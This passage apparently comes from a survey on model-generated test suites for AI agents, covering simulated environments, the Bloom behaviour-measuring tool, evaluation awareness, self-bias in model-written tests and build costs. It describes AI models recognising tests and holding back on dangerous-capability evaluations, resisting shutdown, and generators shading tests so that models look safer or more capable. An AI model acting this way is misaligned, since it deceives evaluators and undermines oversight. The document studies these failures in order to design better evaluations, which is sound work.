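| Profile and scenarios | 54.3% | 11.8% | 8.6% | 43.8% (39.3–49.4) |
| Without the profile | 78.5% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 40.2% (33.7–46.1) |
| Without the scenarios | 24.9% | 9.1% | 5.5% | 42.7% (37.1–46.1) |

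Without the profile, the generator turned most scenarios into programming jobs. Without the scenarios, task types were more evenly spread, but the tasks came with fewer working materials. The training scores overlap too much to show that removing either one affected the trained model's performance.

The manual audit is more useful for someone building a test. Zhao and colleagues inspected 100 task packages for clarity, completeness, a working environment, difficulty and leaked solutions. Most scored at least 4 out of 5 on every criterion, and none scored below 3. The packages made without the profile also scored well, so a reviewer reading them one by one would have approved them without noticing that almost four in five were software jobs.

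The most common fault, found in a few tasks, was that they contained more work than their stated budget of hours allowed. The generator's instructions may be part of the cause, since they describe the budget as the least time an expert should need. The audit didn't time anyone on the tasks, so nobody knows how large the errors are. In a time-horizon suite, labelling a ten-hour task as four hours would make agents look worse at four-hour work than they are.

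Zhao and colleagues also found no near-duplicates among 5,600 scenarios at a cosine threshold of 0.85, but this result was almost guaranteed because the pipeline had already rejected every scenario above that threshold. The packages have no verifiers, and Zhao and colleagues say the packages can't yet serve as a benchmark.

### Real software, replicas and simulations

Realism also depends on whether the agent acts on real software or a substitute. Evaluators can't reset many online services the way OpenComputer resets its desktop applications, and some services charge for access or change without warning. Evaluators can instead have a model build a replica of the service or simulate its responses during the run.

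Coding agents can now build working replicas of consumer services. *MyPCBench* (2026) used Claude Code to make 17, including a bank that makes transfers and an airline that issues boarding passes. The environment starts in about 90 seconds and resets from a snapshot. First drafts tend to be incomplete. The clones in *Fara-1.5* (2026) had dead buttons and inconsistent behaviour, and people reviewed them over several rounds. *WebAnything* (2026) needed less labour, with no recorded manual repairs to any of its 85 sites. On the sites it shared with WebHarbor, another set of replicas, it covered 75% of the tested capabilities, compared with 80% for WebHarbor, and its rate of passing all tests was 63.3%, compared with 76.7%.

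A replica may also enforce rules that the original doesn't have. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with 50 recorded interactions with Lark, an office application, restoring the same starting state for each comparison. A plain simulator scored only 53.3% on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, largely because it rejected valid but complicated requests, so an agent that made those requests correctly would have failed. Other replicas make the work too easy. The sites generated in *WebForge* (2026) have no servers behind them, and its shops stock tens to hundreds of products, while a real shop might stock millions.

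In a fully simulated environment, a model writes a plausible reply to each of the agent's actions, so there is no software to build. However, it is hard to keep the replies true to the real system. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) replayed agents' actions from simulations in the real environment. Agents succeeded more often in a simulator that relied on prompting alone than in a more carefully built one, but far fewer of their action sequences worked in the real environment. The prompted simulator could invent a false result and stay consistent with it, so an agent could reach the goal in simulation through actions that would fail in the real environment.

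*From Word to World* (2025) found that simulators stayed accurate over long runs in structured settings but drifted in open-ended ones. Starting simulations from real search results raised one measure of consistency from 56% to nearly 100%. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to keep the state in a database that the agent's tools query. It also cites a study in which training on simulated office tasks worked better than training on real ones, perhaps because the simulated feedback was more regular. That regularity is a drawback in a test because real systems don't provide it.

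| Environment | Fidelity | Cost | Consistency over long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real software | The behaviour users get | Accounts, fees, installation and resetting | High in a sandbox; live services can change during the test |
| Generated replica | Good on functions that someone has tested, with gaps and invented rules elsewhere | Building and review, then cheap to run | High, because code and a database hold the state |
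| Simulation by a model | Plausible replies that may be false | Little to build, but a model call for every reply | Drifts in open-ended settings unless tied to real data |

A simulation is a poor choice for a forty-hour task because an agent may take thousands of steps, and one false reply from the simulation can spoil everything after it. Replicas suit such tasks better, provided the builder has checked the functions the task needs against the original.

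### Bloom and tests of behaviour

Simulation is easier to justify when a test measures how a model behaves rather than whether it finishes a job. Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025), an open-source tool from Anthropic, measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions or resisting shutdown.

Bloom works in four stages. In the understanding stage, an agent reads a description of the behaviour, along with any examples, and works out what to measure. In ideation, it writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. During rollout, an agent plays the user and simulates every tool while the tested model responds. In judgment, a model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set. The main result is the share of runs that score 7 or more.

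A diversity setting controls the number of distinct scenarios as a fraction of the number of runs. At 0.2, a set of 50 runs has ten distinct scenarios with five versions of each. If the correlation between results from versions of the same scenario were 0.3, those 50 runs would estimate the average result about as precisely as 23 independent runs.

Gupta and colleagues checked the judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The result also somewhat overstates how well the judge agrees with human scores, because Gupta and colleagues had refined its prompts based on mistakes made by Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came second with 0.75.

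They then tested whether Bloom could detect behaviour they had introduced deliberately. They gave each of ten models a system prompt telling it to show a particular quirk, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects. Bloom separated nine of the ten from their unaltered versions. The exception was the model told to promote itself, which the unaltered version already did about as often.

These results are good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong, known behaviour and that its best judge ranks transcripts much as people do. They are weaker evidence about behaviour that nobody requested. Gupta and colleagues used the same description to alter each model and to tell Bloom what to look for, which made detection easier than it would be for an unfamiliar tendency. The tests don't show how often the behaviour would occur in real use. The measured rate depends on the model running the scenarios.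 For one quirk, the gap between altered and unaltered models was about six points on the ten-point scale when most models ran the scenarios, but only one point when GPT-5 did.

Bloom also can't replace a verifier. Gupta and colleagues advise against using it to decide whether code works or a task is complete, and its simulated tools have no real consequences. Its long-horizon sabotage test runs for only 15 turns.

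### When models recognise a test

A simulated scenario is less informative if the model can tell that it is simulated, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes models that mention, unprompted, that they are being tested from models that can identify a test when asked. Counting only unprompted mentions misses any suspicion the model doesn't state. Asking the model may overstate the problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not be looking for one while it works.

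In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used both measures on Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model simulates the user and tools that another model interacts with. They showed each tested model a Petri transcript and a real one, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the Petri transcript half the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose it in 14% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2% and GPT-5.5 in 1%.

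To make scenarios more convincing, Ahlqvist and colleagues had the simulating model draft four versions of each action. A copy of the tested model criticised each draft twice, then chose the most realistic. Petri's win rate rose to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 but only 6% for GPT-5.5. Some of the gain came by straying from the test's purpose, as a score for keeping to the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5.

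They also ran coding scenarios inside the harnesses that developers use, such as Claude Code. This raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and by at most three points for the other models. In another experiment, they re-created 50 real coding sessions from each user's opening message. Even then, neither method alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Because the tasks in that comparison were real, the simulated surroundings must account for much of the difference.

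More realistic scenarios made three of the four models behave worse and one behave better. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, more often went along with harmful requests when they were buried in routine work, though it had refused blunter versions. GPT-5.5 behaved better because the realistic scenarios rarely triggered the drastic actions it had taken in the artificial ones. Other evidence is also mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews one study in which shifting a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, in directions that differed between models, and another in which adding or removing remarks about testing in open models' reasoning had small effects at most.

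It matters less whether an agent recognises a test of ability. An agent that suspects the shop's migration is a test still has to move the orders to pass. Recognition matters more when a test is meant to show that an agent cannot do something dangerous, because a model that recognised the test might hold back. Builders of such tests can't remove every clue. As the UK case study points out, some dangerous tasks are unlike anything people currently give to models, so the task itself is a reason for suspicion.

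### Checking a suite against real work

Practitioners are well placed to judge whether a task is realistic. A builder can mix generated tasks with real ones, hide which are which, and ask people in the field whether they have done a job like this, what is missing and how long it would take. Experts may call any written exercise artificial out of habit, and their ratings of the real tasks show how strong that habit is. Model ratings cannot yet replace expert ones. Ahlqvist and colleagues state that they had not validated their realism scores against human judgment.

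Usage data shows what people ask agents to do. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two methods that build on it. One replays recorded agent sessions and adds a test at the end, and the other has a new model continue real conversations with identifying details removed. Builders can also weight each task family's score by its share of real requests, so that tasks that are easy to generate don't dominate the average. But people mostly give agents work they expect agents to manage, so a suite drawn only from usage data will lack the harder jobs a long-horizon test needs. Occupational data such as O*NET can help fill that gap.

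The third check is whether a generated suite ranks agents in the same order as one that people built. There is little evidence so far. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) ran two agents on its generated websites and on OSWorld, a human-built test of computer use. Their success rates were 7.4% and 14.1% on the generated sites, and 24.5% and 27.3% on OSWorld. The order was the same, but with two agents that would happen half the time by chance. *WebForge* calls its ranking of four models "broadly consistent" with other benchmarks but does not formally compare the rankings. Bloom ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves, in the same order as Anthropic's own assessment, but Gupta and colleagues had given Bloom examples modelled on that assessment.

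A convincing comparison needs a dozen or more agents from several developers, including some of similar overall ability. Almost any test will rank a frontier model above a small one, so a high correlation across a wide range of agents is easy to get. Disagreements about how closely matched agents rank are more useful, because reading the agents' runs can reveal whether the generated tasks reward something that real work doesn't. One possible cause is that the tasks favor the model that wrote them.

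## When models write the tests for models

A test suite written by a model might favour that model, a problem people often call circularity. The term covers four separate concerns. Self-bias is the advantage a model has on tests it wrote or grades. A shared blind spot is a mistake that both the generator and the solver make, so the tests don't expose it. The generator's own ability may also limit the tests, because it can't write a task it can't conceive of and may be unable to check a hard answer. Finally, a generator could have a reason to skew its tests, such as making its developer's other models look more capable or less dangerous than they are.

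Researchers have measured self-bias and shared errors, mostly on short questions, and they have some evidence about the ceiling. Their methods would detect some effects of deliberate shading but could not tell it apart from accidental bias.

### Self-bias from writing and from judging

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied self-bias in machine translation, where writing a test can be separated from grading it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages with little written material online, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated every text into English. In the writing-only condition, an independent scoring program rated the translations. In the judging-only condition, the models rated translations of texts that people had written. In the combined condition, the same model wrote the texts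 and rated the translations.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues converted the ratings into rankings from first to third. They defined self-bias as the gap between a model's rank on its own test and its average rank on the other two models' tests. The table shows how many places each model gained on its own test.

| Model | Writing only | Judging only | Writing and judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
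| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

When one model both wrote the test and judged the outputs, it came first on its own test in all three cases, so someone choosing a translation system would have picked a different one depending on the test. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the writing and judging biases compound. The combined bias was larger than the writing bias for every model, but it clearly exceeded the judging bias only for Claude. The judging figures come from a separate breakdown, so small differences between them and the other figures mean little.

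The writing bias seems to come from repetition. In languages a model handles poorly, it reuses a few patterns, which it then translates better than other models do. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times. To test whether variety helps, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues kept the 50 texts out of each 200 that least resembled the model's other texts. Compared with a random 50, this reduced the writing bias by just under a fifth for Gemini and GPT-4.1. Claude's small bias of 0.05 places became an equally small disadvantage. When the models also acted as judges, choosing varied texts helped Gemini and Claude but had no clear effect on GPT-4.1.

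When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the combined bias never exceeded 0.15 places in either direction. That is mildly reassuring for agent tasks, which are mostly in English and popular programming languages. The bias could return when a generator works with software it barely knows. The study covered only three models and tested them on translation and chat prompts, not long agent tasks.

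Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, looked for the causes of self-bias in questions with definite answers. They divided each model's score by the average score of seven models, then compared this relative score on the model's own questions and on a human-written benchmark. Relative scores were higher on the models' own questions, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was exactly average on the human benchmark would score about 10% above average on its own mathematics test.

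Three experiments then isolated possible causes. The first measured the effect of wording by having the model paraphrase human-written questions. The second measured the effect of topic by using the model's questions with another model's wording and answers. The third measured the effect of wrong answers by keeping the human questions but letting the model write the answer key. The answer key accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake in the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and so gets credit for it.

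The same thing could happen in an agent task. Suppose the model that generates the shop migration task writes a verifier that treats the unnamed second currency as euros. A solver based on the same model may also treat it as euros and pass. Another solver that finds an old bank record showing the currency was Swiss francs would fail. Taking the right answer from an outside source should therefore remove more self-bias than rewording the instruction.

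Yuan and colleagues also reduced the bias by combining generators. The models pooled their lists of topics, paraphrased one another's questions and corrected their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. The method then gave more weight to tests whose results agreed with the combined results. Self-bias fell close to zero, and the average correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. This procedure reduces mistakes peculiar to one model but can't correct mistakes that all the models make.

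### Evidence from tests closer to agent work

More recently, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models favour their own answers. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered doctors' questions and ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. The study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Every model favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated consultations of two to eight turns, the average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places and did not clearly change with length. Even an eight-turn consultation is much shorter than a day-long task with tools.

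For agents that call tools, the results are more mixed. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's judgments with those of a program. Overall, GPT-5.4 overrated its own runs by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the range for runs by other models. But it overrated itself by 0.172 on whether the calls came in the right order, and it overrated no other model by more than 0.008 on that criterion. An average over several criteria can therefore hide a large bias on one of them.

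*PADMÉ* (2026) found no consistent self-preference among three models judging agents' runs. One was 9.1 percentage points more accurate when judging its own runs than when judging others', one was about equally accurate, and one was 15.7 points less accurate. The differences mostly followed how hard the runs were to judge.

Program-based grading avoids a judge's preferences, but a model may still have an advantage on tasks it wrote. *Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for that advantage. Nine models each wrote ten environments, which were small interactive programs with hidden states. Every model then attempted all 90, including its own, with at most 24 actions to reach each goal. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 92% of GPT-5.6 Sol's environments, while Sol solved 75% of DeepSeek's. These figures compare the two models, but estimating self-bias also requires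 each model's score on its own environments. The supplementary material includes every outcome, so readers can make that estimate.

### Estimating self-bias from crossed results

Suppose models A and B each write a suite, and both models attempt both suites.

| Solver | Score on A's tasks | Score on B's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 62 | 66 |

Each model wins on its own suite. A's own score is 10 points above its score on B's tasks, but that isn't a measure of its self-bias because A's tasks may simply be easier. The crossed results remove this difference. Assume that a score is the sum of the solver's ability, the easiness of the suite and, on the solver's own suite, its self-bias. Adding the two own-suite scores and subtracting the other two cancels both ability and easiness:

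$$\frac{(70 + 66) - (60 + 62)}{2} = 7$$

The average self-bias is therefore 7 points. If both models have the same self-bias, A is only one point more capable than B, and A's suite is three points easier than B's.

These four scores aren't enough to work out how much of the bias is A's and how much is B's, but testing a third model from another developer can help. If it scores 63 on both suites, the suites are equally easy, and A's bias is 10 points while B's is 4. If it scores 64 on A's tasks and 58 on B's, A's suite is 6 points easier, so A's bias is 4 points and B's is 10. This works only if the third model has no advantage of its own on either suite.

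The assumption that the effects add up fails for scores near 0% and 100%. If both models already score 98% on an easy suite, there is no room for a seven-point advantage. Converting the scores to log-odds, the scale used in METR's logistic curve, partly solves the problem.

The larger difficulty for long tasks is sample size. If the two models' results were unrelated, the 95% margin of error would be about 6.6 points with 200 independent tasks in each suite, and about 17 with 30. The margins shrink somewhat when both models tend to pass the same tasks, but a seven-point bias would still be easy to miss with 30 forty-hour tasks. Builders could estimate the bias on shorter tasks from the same generator, though it might differ on long ones.

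Tuning tasks against particular solvers can also look like self-bias. In *Environment Duels*, each authoring model revised its environments after seeing how other models had played them, partly to close the shortcuts those models had found. Such revisions could make an environment harder for the other models than for its author. Similarly, a builder who keeps revising tasks until one model fails will put that model at a disadvantage.

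One simple precaution is to leave each model's own tasks out of its score. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin et al., 2026) does this in a contest where 19 models write mathematics problems for one another. Each model is then scored on a slightly different set of problems, so the paper estimates the models' abilities and the problems' difficulties together. Excluding a model's own problems removes its direct advantage from having written them, though related models from the same developer may still benefit.

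### Errors that different models share

Crossed results show only advantages that differ between models. If A and B misread an instruction in the same way, each passes the other's faulty verifier and the estimate does not change.

Models share many such errors, even across developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

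Using a model from another family may help less than expected. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimating unknown quantities tended to miss the same items in the same direction, and the errors of same-family pairs were not distinguishably more alike than those of other pairs. Results were more encouraging in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), where models reviewed work for faults. Two sessions with the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, while different models shared 37–46%. A second model is therefore worth having as a reviewer, but its findings overlap too much with the first model's to count as independent.

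How often models make the same mistake depends on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used a panel of four models from different families. All four agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 hard science questions, and 4 of those were genuine shared errors that came from a common convention or assumption. On 530 mathematics problems, the panel was never unanimously wrong. Unstated requirements in agent tasks are probably more like the science cases, because the solver has to choose a convention.

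Different models also write similar tests. In *Environment Duels*, eight of the nine models that wrote tests used parity rules (rules that depend on whether a number is odd or even) without being asked to. A suite written by models from eight developers can still consist of variations on the same puzzle.

### The ERI defence

*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) defends model-written tests in detail. GPT-5 Mini wrote 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers. Seven models answered about a tenth of them, and three judges from different companies scored the responses against the reference answers on a five-point scale. GPT-5 had the highest average, 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31.

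In defence, Naser and colleagues argue that wrong reference answers affect all models equally and so don't change their ranking. They also argue that the generator, solvers and judges "share no training pipeline". They take the high scores of three leading models on 68.8% of questions as a sign that the reference answers are sound. Finally, they treat the share of questions on which leading models scored 3 or below (1.7%) as an upper bound on the share of reference answers the generator made up.

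The claim of equal effect conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding that wrong answers in the key were the largest source of self-bias. The claim of independence is also weak, because the generator, the winning model and one of the judges all come from OpenAI. The ranking stayed the same whichever judge Naser and colleagues used, which is good evidence that no single judge decided it. But every judge compared the responses with the same reference answers from GPT-5 Mini, so the judges' agreement can't rule out an advantage for GPT-5.

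The 1.7% is not an upper bound if models share errors. When the leading models repeat the generator's mistake, their responses match the wrong reference answer and score well. Suppose a share *e* of reference answers is wrong, and the leading models repeat a share *c* of those errors. The method detects only the rest:

$$\text{detected share} = e(1-c)$$

If the detected share is 1.7% and the models repeat half of the errors, the true error rate is 3.4%. If they repeat 80%, it is 8.5%. The 1.7% may also include questions that have correct reference answers but were hard for the models, which would make the true rate lower. Only an outside check can determine the true rate, and Naser and colleagues plan to have experts review a sample against engineering codes and standards.

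The ranking is still useful where the differences are large. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 2.96, and shared errors are unlikely to explain its 1.5-point gap with GPT-5. The 0.17-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 is much less reliable. Claude could write reference answers for a sample of the same questions, and rescoring both models against them would show whether the gap depends on which model writes the reference answers.

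### How high the generator's ceiling is

*Environment Duels* suggests that a model can write a task it couldn't solve. The best solvers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not write the hardest environments. Three smaller models wrote nine of the ten environments that Opus 5 failed at least once. Some of those failures may have been bad luck, since Opus 5 had only four attempts at each environment without a hint. Still, the ability to write hard tasks clearly doesn't depend only on the ability to solve them.

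Models also write harder tasks when they plan and revise them. In *MathDuels*, solvers got 5.1% of problems wrong when the four strongest author models wrote them in one step. The error rate rose to 9.5% when the author model first planned how to make a problem hard, and to 25.0% when it then revised the problem to require deeper reasoning. Some of that increase could come from flawed problems that the checking model missed. In *Environment Duels*, one round of revision based on other models' play lowered the average pass rate from 84.9% to 78.5%.

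These gains have limits. Even with all three steps, every other model solved 39% of the valid problems in *MathDuels*. The experiments also don't show that models can identify the kinds of work that most need testing. Models were asked for hard problems in given fields, which is a narrower job than the one in METR's exercise, where researchers reportedly found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. Models may well be able to write tasks that are hard to solve but still have limited ability to decide what to test.

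### Giving the generator an advantage

A generator can write tasks it could not solve itself if it has something the solver lacks. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover sufficiently large ones from their product in a reasonable time. TEV and VHD-Play use a similar difference. They fix the answer first and hide the data or equation behind it.

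An outside program can also provide the reference, as the original software does in MirrorCode. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses conventional optimisation software during training to check both the problems a model writes and the solutions it proposes. *Search Self-play* (2025) instead gives the question writer search tools and verified outside documents, so it can ask about facts it did not know. The effect is similar when the generator has more time than the solver, because it can test ideas and discard the ones that fail.

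*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these advantages in a benchmark called Merlin-Bench. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a simple, reliable verifier that a claim is true. The agent is the prover in Merlin-Bench, and an ordinary program is the verifier.

One of the problems asks the agent to prove that two networks of points and lines are different, even after someone relabels the points. In each round, the verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks which one it was. If the networks really differ, an agent that understands the difference can answer every time. If they are the same, it can only guess. After *k* rounds, the chance of guessing correctly every time is

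$$2^{-k}$$

which for 23 rounds is about one in 8.4 million, the highest chance the benchmark allows for a false proof to pass. The verifier can therefore be certain enough of the result without being able to solve the problem itself.

To create a test, a construction agent searches the literature for a special structure that makes a generally hard problem manageable. It then writes a verifier, a program that produces examples with this structure, and a reference method that uses the structure. The agent being tested isn't told about the structure. The construction agent confirms that the verifier accepts the reference method's proofs and rejects some invalid ones.

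Two further checks test whether each task is feasible and whether it is difficult. In the feasibility check, GPT-5.6 Sol is given the hidden structure and the reference solution, and must complete the proof within ten minutes. In the difficulty check, weaker models attempt the task without this information, and at least one must fail. A task that no model solves unaided could be either hard or impossible, but passing the feasibility check shows that it is possible. People then reviewed all 100 finished tests and confirmed that they were correct.

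Shu and colleagues accepted a test only if GPT-5.6 Sol completed it when given the hidden information. Without that information, Sol completed an average of 62 tests, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41. On the 40 tests that require several rounds of proof, Terra passed 9 with the ordinary instruction and 22 when told how the example was constructed and what strategy to use. Lacking the hidden information accounts for much of the difficulty but not all of it, since about 44% of Sol's failed runs on these 40 tests involved practical errors, such as mishandling the exchange with the verifier.

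Some circularity remains because tests that Sol couldn't complete even when given the solution were excluded, although another model might have completed them. This may slightly favour Sol. The difficulty check is also lenient, since one weaker model could fail by chance. More importantly, the tests take only minutes and cover problems with precise mathematical definitions. The same two checks could work for a forty-hour software task if the generator kept a record of the faults it planted, but no interactive proof could certify that a business report gives good advice.

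### When a generator has a reason to shade its tests

A competition can give a model a reason to write bad tests. *MathDuels* describes the contest to each model in the instructions and gives it credit for writing problems that other models fail. A model could therefore gain by writing a problem that looks hard but has a wrong answer key, because a solver that found the right answer would be marked wrong.

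The contest has two safeguards against this. A separate model reviews each problem that at least one solver appears to have failed, and either removes it as ill-posed or selects the correct answer. If the author's answer was wrong, the problem can count for no more than the average difficulty of the author's correctly answered problems. For example, if that average is 1,400 points, the author gets credit for only 1,400 on a flawed problem with a difficulty of 2,000. The rule removes the reward for flawed problems, whether accidental or deliberate, but doesn't measure how often models write them deliberately.

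A generator could shade an agent suite in several ways. It could leave a shortcut that only closely related models would recognise. Crossed results might reveal this, since models from other developers would do worse on the suite. To make all models look safe, a generator could write dangerous-capability tasks that no agent can complete. Running the reference solution would expose most of these. It could also leave out the kinds of tasks on which models are most dangerous. Checking tasks one at a time would not reveal that omission, so people rather than the generator should decide what a safety suite has to cover.

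Builders can test these defences by secretly instructing a generator to write tests that favour its own model family or hide a particular ability, then measuring how often their usual checks detect the bias. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom in a similar way, by giving models deliberate quirks. Failing to detect the instructed bias would be a clear warning about the checks, but detecting it would not prove that they could catch a more careful model.

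### When similar pipelines produce the training tasks

Developers now train models on tasks from pipelines much like those evaluators use, so even new tasks may favour a model that was trained on similar ones. Comparing results on tests written by different models won't necessarily reveal this advantage, because it depends on what a model was trained on rather than who wrote the test.

Training on generated environments can make a model more capable. Jin and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.8-27B, each on 200 environments generated by one of four models. Average scores on five outside benchmarks rose by 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol's environments, 1.3 with Qwen's own, 1.1 with Inkling-Small's and 0.1 with DeepSeek's. Because the benchmarks came from other sources, familiarity with a particular model's environments can't easily explain these gains.

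A model can also benefit from such experience without further training. Shu and colleagues had models write study guides based on their attempts at Merlin-Bench's abstract problems, then gave the guides to fresh agents working on 48 practical verification tasks. For comparison, other agents received guides written without access to those attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 64.6% to 72.9%, and Terra's from 36.1% to 43.1%. Terra scored higher still, 51.4%, with Sol's guide. However, Sol did slightly worse with the guide on one of two outside benchmarks (83.1% compared with 84.4%).

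Naser and colleagues released ERI as one generated collection, split into 45,415 questions for training, 2,671 for validation and 5,343 for testing. They removed exact duplicates, but all three parts use the same generator, categories and answer format. A model trained on the training questions may score well on the test questions partly because it has learned how GPT-5 Mini answers engineering questions.

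Evaluators seldom know exactly what a developer trained on, but they can look for uneven improvement. Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor on generated tasks and 8 points higher on private human-written tasks of similar length and difficulty. Familiarity with generated tasks could explain some of the 12-point difference. That explanation becomes more likely if models from a developer known to train heavily on such tasks consistently show a larger gap than other developers' models. The comparison needs a fresh set of human-written tasks, so people still have to write some tasks, though fewer than they would without generation.

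## What a usable task costs, and whether generation closes the lag

Model fees for generating a task are now so small that they are a poor guide to the cost of a finished test. Shen and colleagues report one to three cents per environment in VHD-Play, and Huang and colleagues report about $1.08 per task their pipeline accepted. Both figures cover only the model's work in writing the task. For long tasks, most of the spending and much of the delay come after that.

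### What the reported prices leave out

Shen and colleagues calculated their figure from token counts. An accepted environment took about 900 input tokens and 6,300 output tokens, which they priced at the lowest public rates they could find. For Qwen3.7-Max, the stronger of the two generators they compared, that rate was a half-price promotion. At the ordinary rate, the same tokens would cost about 3.4 cents instead of 1.7.

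The weaker generator, a 35-billion-parameter model, had much cheaper tokens, but its environments were not much cheaper. Shen and colleagues requested 30 environments from it and got 22, of which 21 passed the replay check. It averaged 2.5 attempts per delivered environment. Qwen3.7-Max delivered all 30, averaging 1.03 attempts each, and all of them passed.

The price also excludes the labor of the people who wrote a sampler and a solver for each mathematical family, and the programs that replay known solutions through the generated tools. Replay works for only eight of the eleven families. A new environment in an existing family costs a few cents, but a new kind of task first requires an engineer's work.

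The $1.08 excludes the cost of evaluating models and measuring depth. It also excludes the cost of building environments, because Huang and colleagues started from ones that other people had already packaged.

Their run lengths and model prices allow a rough estimate of the missing costs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 46 turns per run and finished with about 58,500 tokens in its context. A model rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so if the text grows steadily, it reads about 1.3 million tokens in a run. At $0.30 per million, that is about 40 cents. Measuring a depth of 40 turns takes more than 25 runs, but most of them stop early, so the total would be around $1.50, more than it cost to write the task.

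Stronger models cost far more to run. Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so a run of the same size would cost $7 or $8. If three models at that price each attempted a task five times, the runs would add over $100 to a task that cost one dollar to generate. Discounts for repeated text would reduce these costs, but trial runs would still cost much more than generation.

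### A worked example

A builder pays for rejected candidates as well as accepted ones. Let *g* be the cost of generating one candidate, *t* the cost of its trial runs, *r* the cost of reviewing it, and *s* the share of candidates accepted. If *b* is the cost of human baselines for each accepted task, then

$$\text{cost per usable task} = \frac{g + t + r}{s} + b$$

Suppose a builder wants 30 tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. Model fees are $50 per candidate, far more than Huang and colleagues paid, because the tasks are much larger. Each candidate gets six trial runs at $250 each, about the price of one successful attempt at MirrorCode's gotree. An engineer then reviews the candidate for eight hours at $100 an hour. One candidate in four is accepted, and three people, paid the same hourly rate, complete each accepted task.

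For comparison, suppose an engineer spends 80 hours writing each candidate task by hand, and half of these candidates are good enough. All the figures are assumptions chosen to show how the costs interact.

| | Generated | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one candidate | $50 | $8,000 |
| Trial runs for one candidate | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Review of one candidate | $800 | $800 |
| Share accepted | 25% | 50% |
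| Cost per accepted task, before baselines | $9,400 | $20,600 |
| Three human baselines | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Cost per usable task | $21,400 | $32,600 |

Using a model to generate tasks lowers the suite's total cost by about a third, from $978,000 to $642,000. The generator's fees account for $200 of each $21,400 task, so a free generator would save less than 1%. Raising the share of generated candidates accepted from 25% to 50% would save $4,700 per task.

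If fewer than about 11% of candidates were accepted, the generated tasks would cost more than the hand-written ones, because the builder would spend so much on testing and reviewing rejects. Huang and colleagues accepted 77% of their candidates, but they only required each one to pass a replay of its reference solution. Fewer would probably also pass trial runs and expert review.

Running the cheapest checks first can also lower the cost. The formula assumes that every candidate goes through all the checks. If static review and replay cost almost nothing and remove half of the candidates first, the builder pays for trial runs and expert review on only two candidates per accepted task instead of four. The cost before baselines then falls from $9,400 to $4,800.

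Most of the cost is still people's time, with review and baselines making up $15,200 of the $21,400. The $12,000 for baselines assumes that everyone who starts a task finishes it. If two of every five people give up halfway, getting three successes also means paying for 40 hours of failed attempts, which raises the baseline cost to $16,000.

Running the suite costs another $45,000 for each model tested, based on six runs of each of the 30 tasks at $250 a run.

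### Estimating human times without timing people

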